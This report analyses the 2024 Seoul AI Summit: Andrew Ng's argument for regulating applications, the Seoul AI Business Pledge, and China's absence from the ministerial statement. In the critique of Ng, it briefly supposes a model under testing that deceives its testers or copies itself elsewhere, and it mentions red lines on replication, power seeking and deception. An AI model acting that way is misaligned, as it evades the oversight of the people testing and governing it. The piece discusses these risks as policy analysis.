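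Yeom Jae-ho, president of Taejae University, chaired the first expert session, which was about digital rights. Kang Do-hyun, the second vice-minister of science and ICT, presented South Korea's Digital Bill of Rights and the 20 policy tasks the government had drawn from it the day before. According to Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite*, the speakers agreed that AI would affect people's mental health as well as their rights and freedoms. A Polish official said teenagers in her country spent more than six hours a day on their phones, and called for watermarks on AI-generated content.

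The industry speakers were supportive. A policy lead at Amazon Web Services Korea called the charter "a kind of guardrail", and Ha Jung-woo of Naver Cloud said his company always asked for users' consent before using their data to improve its models. Cho Jun-hee, chair of the Korea Software Industry Association, asked for flexible laws and for consultative bodies to bring the various interests together.

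Marc Raibert, founder of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, gave one of the two keynotes at the opening. He hoped that robots would take over dirty and dangerous work and eventually help elderly and disabled people at home. But he said that about 100 companies expected to make humanoid robots by the end of 2024, and that none yet seemed able to build one that did useful work.

### Andrew Ng's case for regulating applications

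The other keynote speaker was Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who also runs the investment firm AI Fund. He argued that governments should regulate what people build with AI rather than the underlying technology. Asia Business Daily's *AI Scholar Professor Andrew Ng* reported that he compared AI to electric motors, saying that anyone who tried to make motors themselves safe would end up with very small ones. Ng also defended open-source software and accused some of its opponents of lobbying to protect their investments.

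Ng (2023) had made the argument more fully the previous December in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which distinguishes a technology, such as a motor, from its applications, such as a blender or an electric car. In his view, a regulator can list what might go wrong with a blender, but not with every possible use of a motor. Similarly, an AI model in a company's data centre is "a piece of math" until somebody builds it into an application, such as a tool for diagnosing disease. The regulator can then require the diagnoses to be accurate.

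Ng also objected to measuring a model's danger by its size. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a machine in a weapons laboratory. He would set stricter rules for applications that could do serious harm and for those with many users.

That afternoon the ministers took a different view, recognising that a model's capabilities could pose severe risks even before anyone had built a product with it. They agreed with Ng on some points, since their criteria for assessing a model include its uses, setting and reach. They also proposed to assess models by capability rather than size, so the horsepower objection barely applies to them. It applies much more to the EU and South Korean laws that have since used training computation as a threshold.

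The motor analogy fails for weapons because a motor can't explain to its owner how to make a pathogen. The maker of a medical device will apply for approval, but a terrorist who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help won't, so the company behind the model may be the only one able to step in early. Ng could reply that the chatbot is an application, and regulators can require its developer to make it refuse such requests. That works only until the company publishes the model for download, because users can then remove the safeguards. Ng wants companies to remain free to publish models this way.

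Ng's argument is even harder to apply to evasion of human oversight. By his definition, a model still being tested in a data centre is not yet an application. But if it deceived its testers or copied itself to another computer, it could do harm before any rules for applications covered it.

Ng replies that such dangers are very unlikely. In his Senate statement, he estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century by multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance that a leading system goes rogue at under 0.1 per cent, that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at under 1 per cent, and that it gains the means to kill everyone at under 1 per cent. The result is 1 in 10 million. Ng presented this as an illustration of the method, and it is a useful one, but the result depends on the later steps staying unlikely once the first has happened. A system able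 to go rogue unnoticed might also be good at hiding and at acquiring power. If, in that case, the second and third steps each had a 50 per cent chance, the result would be 1 in 4,000.

Ng's argument about biological weapons was better supported at the time. He wrote that advice on winning an Olympic medal doesn't make anyone an Olympic athlete, and that laboratory work is similarly hard to learn from a chatbot. The interim scientific report had reached a similar conclusion about the systems then available. Finding out whether this holds for later models requires testing those models. Ng himself wanted the US government to fund agencies to work out realistic scenarios and estimate their likelihood.

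Ng left Seoul encouraged. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, an article in his newsletter, reported that most government leaders there "seemed to give little credence to science-fiction risks, such as AI takeover". But ministers from 27 countries had just adopted a statement with a paragraph on models that evade human oversight and replicate themselves, so the leaders may have expressed more scepticism in conversation than in the statement.

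### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

Fourteen companies joined the pledge that Lee announced at the forum. Six are South Korean (Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom) and eight are foreign (Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) lists Cisco as having joined in August 2024.

Six of the original 14 companies had not joined the previous day's Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom. The pledge therefore brought in more South Korean companies, along with firms better known for software that uses AI than for the most powerful models. Unlike the commitments, it didn't require companies to set risk thresholds, publish a safety framework or promise to stop work on a model that proved too dangerous.

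The companies did commit to managing risks internally, responding to safety incidents and considering the results of outside evaluations, such as those by a safety institute in their home country, "where appropriate". They also promised to "work towards" ways of identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and to pursue measures against its use to mislead people. The Korea Times reported a firmer account from Lee, who said the companies had agreed to implement measures to identify AI content by watermark.

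The remaining promises follow the ministers' sections on innovation and inclusivity fairly closely. The companies would work with small firms and start-ups, for example through innovation funds and technical advice, and train people through internships and links with universities. They would also join international efforts to build AI skills and resources in developing countries, and launch services for socially vulnerable groups.

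The 14 companies committed to "sustaining our investment" in state-of-the-art models under their pledge's heading of "sustainable development and innovation". They promised nothing on energy use, the environment or efficient chips, although ministers encouraged companies that same day to consider their electricity consumption and these 14 were among the best placed to do so.

The software industry association BSA (2024), which has members among the signatories, welcomed the pledge as an addition to international work on AI safety. Lee called it a voluntary commitment, and the companies set no deadline, agreed to no progress reports and appointed no one to check on them. No one appears to have since published an assessment of whether they kept their promises. Many of the promises would be hard to assess, because a company that has run a few internships and advised some start-ups has arguably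 done what it promised.

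## Who attended, who signed, and China's absence from the list

China sent officials to the Ministers' Session but is the only government on the published attendance lists that did not sign the statement. Beijing does not appear to have given a reason, so the best evidence of its motives is what it has signed and refused to sign elsewhere.

### The 27 countries

Reports differ on whether 27 or 28 countries signed, but they all refer to the same list. The preamble names the ministers of 27 countries and "the representative of the European Union". The Australian government counts these as 27 countries and the EU, while Asia Business Daily wrote of 28 countries. A photo caption in the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) reads "28 countries and international organizations". The count is also easy to confuse with that of the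 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed, including China.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a list of 19 governments that took part in the Ministers' Session. Comparing it with the signatories gives three groups:

| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| On Japan's list and adopted the statement (18) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States |
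| Adopted the statement but not on Japan's list (9) | Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria |
| On Japan's list but did not adopt the statement (1) | China |

Japan's list covers only "main participants", so it doesn't show that the nine stayed away. The UK government's list for the whole summit has the same 19 governments plus Italy, whose leader had adopted the Seoul Declaration the day before. Still, Japan's list may be more complete than its heading suggests. Asia Business Daily reported delegations from 21 "entities", including the EU and the United Nations, which matches the total of 19 governments and those two bodies. Governments usually settle the wording of such texts before they meet, so a country could easily have adopted this one without sending anybody to Seoul.

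Official attendance lists can also be wrong. Britain did not list China among the participants in the senior meeting on the second day at Bletchley, but China's science ministry said afterwards that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended, The Japan Times reported.

If the lists for Seoul are roughly right, the statement's signatories came from a wider range of regions than the countries that attended the discussion. Rwanda was the only one of the three African signatories to attend, and neither of the two Latin American signatories did. These absences are a little awkward because the ministers use the statement to encourage developing countries to take part in discussions about AI.

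### Who left and who joined after Bletchley

Brazil, China and Ireland signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand signed only the Seoul statement, and the other 25 countries signed both. Computer Weekly listed the Bletchley signatories at the time.

The hosts had planned the session for all 30 of these countries. Brazil and Ireland are on neither attendance list, so they may have skipped the meeting. The EU also represented Ireland indirectly, though five other EU members signed in their own names as well. Brazil and Ireland both later signed the final statement of the Paris summit. China's case looks different because Chinese officials were in the building.

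### China's part in the meeting

South Korea's presidential office said beforehand that China did not plan to join the leaders' video session but would send a representative the next day, according to Michigan Public (2024). CSIS, however, wrote that the hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting. So it isn't clear whether China declined to join the leaders' session or wasn't invited.

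The UK government reported in its closing press release that China had taken part in person, with people from government, civil society, academia and "top companies", and had joined the day's discussions on AI safety. The UK's list of participants includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise.

Neither the British nor the Japanese government named the head of China's official delegation, and the name does not seem to appear elsewhere. The person's rank would help show how seriously Beijing took the meeting. It had sent a vice-minister to Bletchley, and it sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris as President Xi Jinping's "special representative", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

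Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 16 that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, but it does not appear on the British participants list. Tencent attended the Ministers' Session but had not joined the commitments. By early 2025, three Chinese firms had signed the Frontier commitments, and 17, including Tencent and Zhipu, had agreed to a separate set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry body. Concordia AI noted that the Chinese commitments include testing and dedicated safety teams but put less emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds.

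### Brian Tse's proposal

The fullest public record of a Chinese contribution to the session is the remarks of Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, which published them. He spoke in the first part, on AI safety, and introduced himself as the head of his organisation, one of ten from academia and civil society that the hosts had invited. He was not speaking for the Chinese government, so his support for international rules on severe risks is little evidence of what its officials said.

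Tse argued that nobody could predict with much confidence how general-purpose AI would develop, so governments should apply the precautionary principle. He wanted them to start by agreeing on "red lines", which he described as risks that the international community may find intolerable. He cited the Bletchley Declaration and a meeting in Beijing that March, where AI scientists had agreed on five red lines: autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. The ministers' two severe risks overlap with much of this list, though the ministers left out cyberattacks. Tse also asked for the scientific report to cover the misuse of chemistry as well as biology.

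Next, he proposed continuous testing to warn early when a model was approaching a red line. The testers would form an international network covering "the key hubs of frontier AI development", which would have to include China. According to Tse, at least one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories there were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking (bypassing a model's safeguards). China was not part of the network of safety institutes that leaders had proposed the day before. Chinese institutions announced their own counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety & Development Association, at the Paris summit.

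Finally, Tse proposed response protocols that would take effect when a model crossed a threshold. They might require more safety research, assurances from the developer and human oversight until the model was "proven safe". He went further than the ministers, who did not specify the consequences.

### A mistaken report that China signed

China is not named in the preamble of the Seoul Ministerial Statement or among the signatories in the British press release, and none of the 14 companies that joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge is Chinese. These lists contradict the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's claim that Chinese officials and firms who came to Seoul on 22 May "signed ministerial and business statements". MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* reported at the time that the countries agreeing did not include China, and two days after the meeting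 the research firm Trivium China ran the headline *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024).

The foundation may have confused the pledge with the previous day's commitments, which Zhipu did make. The foundation was right that no Chinese official signed the leaders' declaration.

### Why China might have held back

In *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, a report for the state-owned China Daily, Yang (2024) listed the governments behind the leaders' declaration and mentioned Zhipu's commitments, but did not mention the ministers' statement. The following account of China's absence is therefore inferred from its other choices.

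| Text | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call to action" on military AI, the Netherlands | February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | No | Yes |
| "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | No | Yes |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Yes | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |

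China seems unlikely to have objected to the ministers' description of the risks. Premier Li Qiang had called human control over AI a red line at Davos four months earlier, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a framework that discussed biological misuse and loss of control. China has kept to this language since. After Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese government said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). This does not prove what Chinese officials thought in May 2024, but it would be odd for them to refuse a statement because it raised concerns about models evading human oversight.

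The statement's references to human rights do not obviously explain China's absence either. The ministers mention human rights law and fundamental freedoms, but China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which also refers to protecting human rights, and it later signed the AI Action Summit statement in Paris, which calls for AI to be "human rights based". The ministers also repeatedly use the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and China had co-sponsored an American resolution on that subject at the UN General Assembly in March 2024.

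The work programme is a more likely reason for China's absence. At Bletchley the governments mostly described risks and resolved to study them, while in Seoul the ministers added practical work on testing and thresholds. China did not have a national AI safety institute, but the statement also allows for "other relevant institutions", so this was not a formal barrier. Chinese regulators already required access to public chatbots before release, but testing models at home is different from testing them under guidelines that foreign institutes help to write.

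China followed a similar pattern at the two summits on military AI, endorsing what Inquirer called a "modest" text at the first and refusing a more detailed blueprint at the second. It was one of about 30 governments at the second summit that did not back the blueprint, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

The statements China signed in Paris and New Delhi have weaker safety provisions than the Seoul statement. In the New Delhi statement, governments mostly "take note of" voluntary platforms and guidance, and even the section on secure AI commits nobody to a test or threshold. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) names 90 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the United States. Of the 27 countries that signed in Seoul, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

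China's exclusion from the leaders' session could also have contributed to its absence from the list. In their preamble, the ministers say they build on three priorities "discussed on day 1" of the summit. China had not been part of that discussion, so signing would have meant endorsing an agenda that a smaller group had set. The leaders had also called for AI to promote "democratic values", although the ministers did not repeat the phrase.

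China had put up with something similar at Bletchley, where Britain left it out of the official photograph for the second-day meeting. But the Bletchley declaration was announced on the first day, so China had already signed it by then. In Seoul the exclusion came first. Chinese officials have since objected to exclusive groups, and in August 2026 the foreign ministry said it opposed dividing countries into camps over AI, according to CRI's *외교부 "AI 문제에서 진영 가르기·대립 반대"* (2026), a Korean-language report from China's state radio. The military summit weakens this explanation, though, because China attended it along with more than 90 other countries and still refused to sign.

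A preference for the United Nations fits China's general diplomacy but does not reliably predict where China will sign. China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang argued at Davos in January 2025 that the UN should play a central role in governing AI. The Paris statement, which China signed, refers to a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, whereas the ministers in Seoul gave the UN no such role. But China also signed the declaration at Bletchley, which was not a UN meeting, and in July 2026 it hosted a non-UN meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in Chengdu that adopted a statement on AI (Wang 2026, *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI*).

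The military case is the most useful comparison because China soon accepted part of what it had turned down. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the blueprint called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over decisions to use them. The blueprint covered much more than nuclear weapons, so China may have had other objections. Still, this suggests that Beijing cares about who negotiates a commitment as well as what it contains.

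The most likely explanation for China's absence from the Seoul list is probably that it accepted the risks were real but did not want to join a programme of thresholds and testing that others had largely designed. But this rests on only six texts. Beijing may simply not have cleared the wording in time, or its delegates may have lacked the authority to agree to it.
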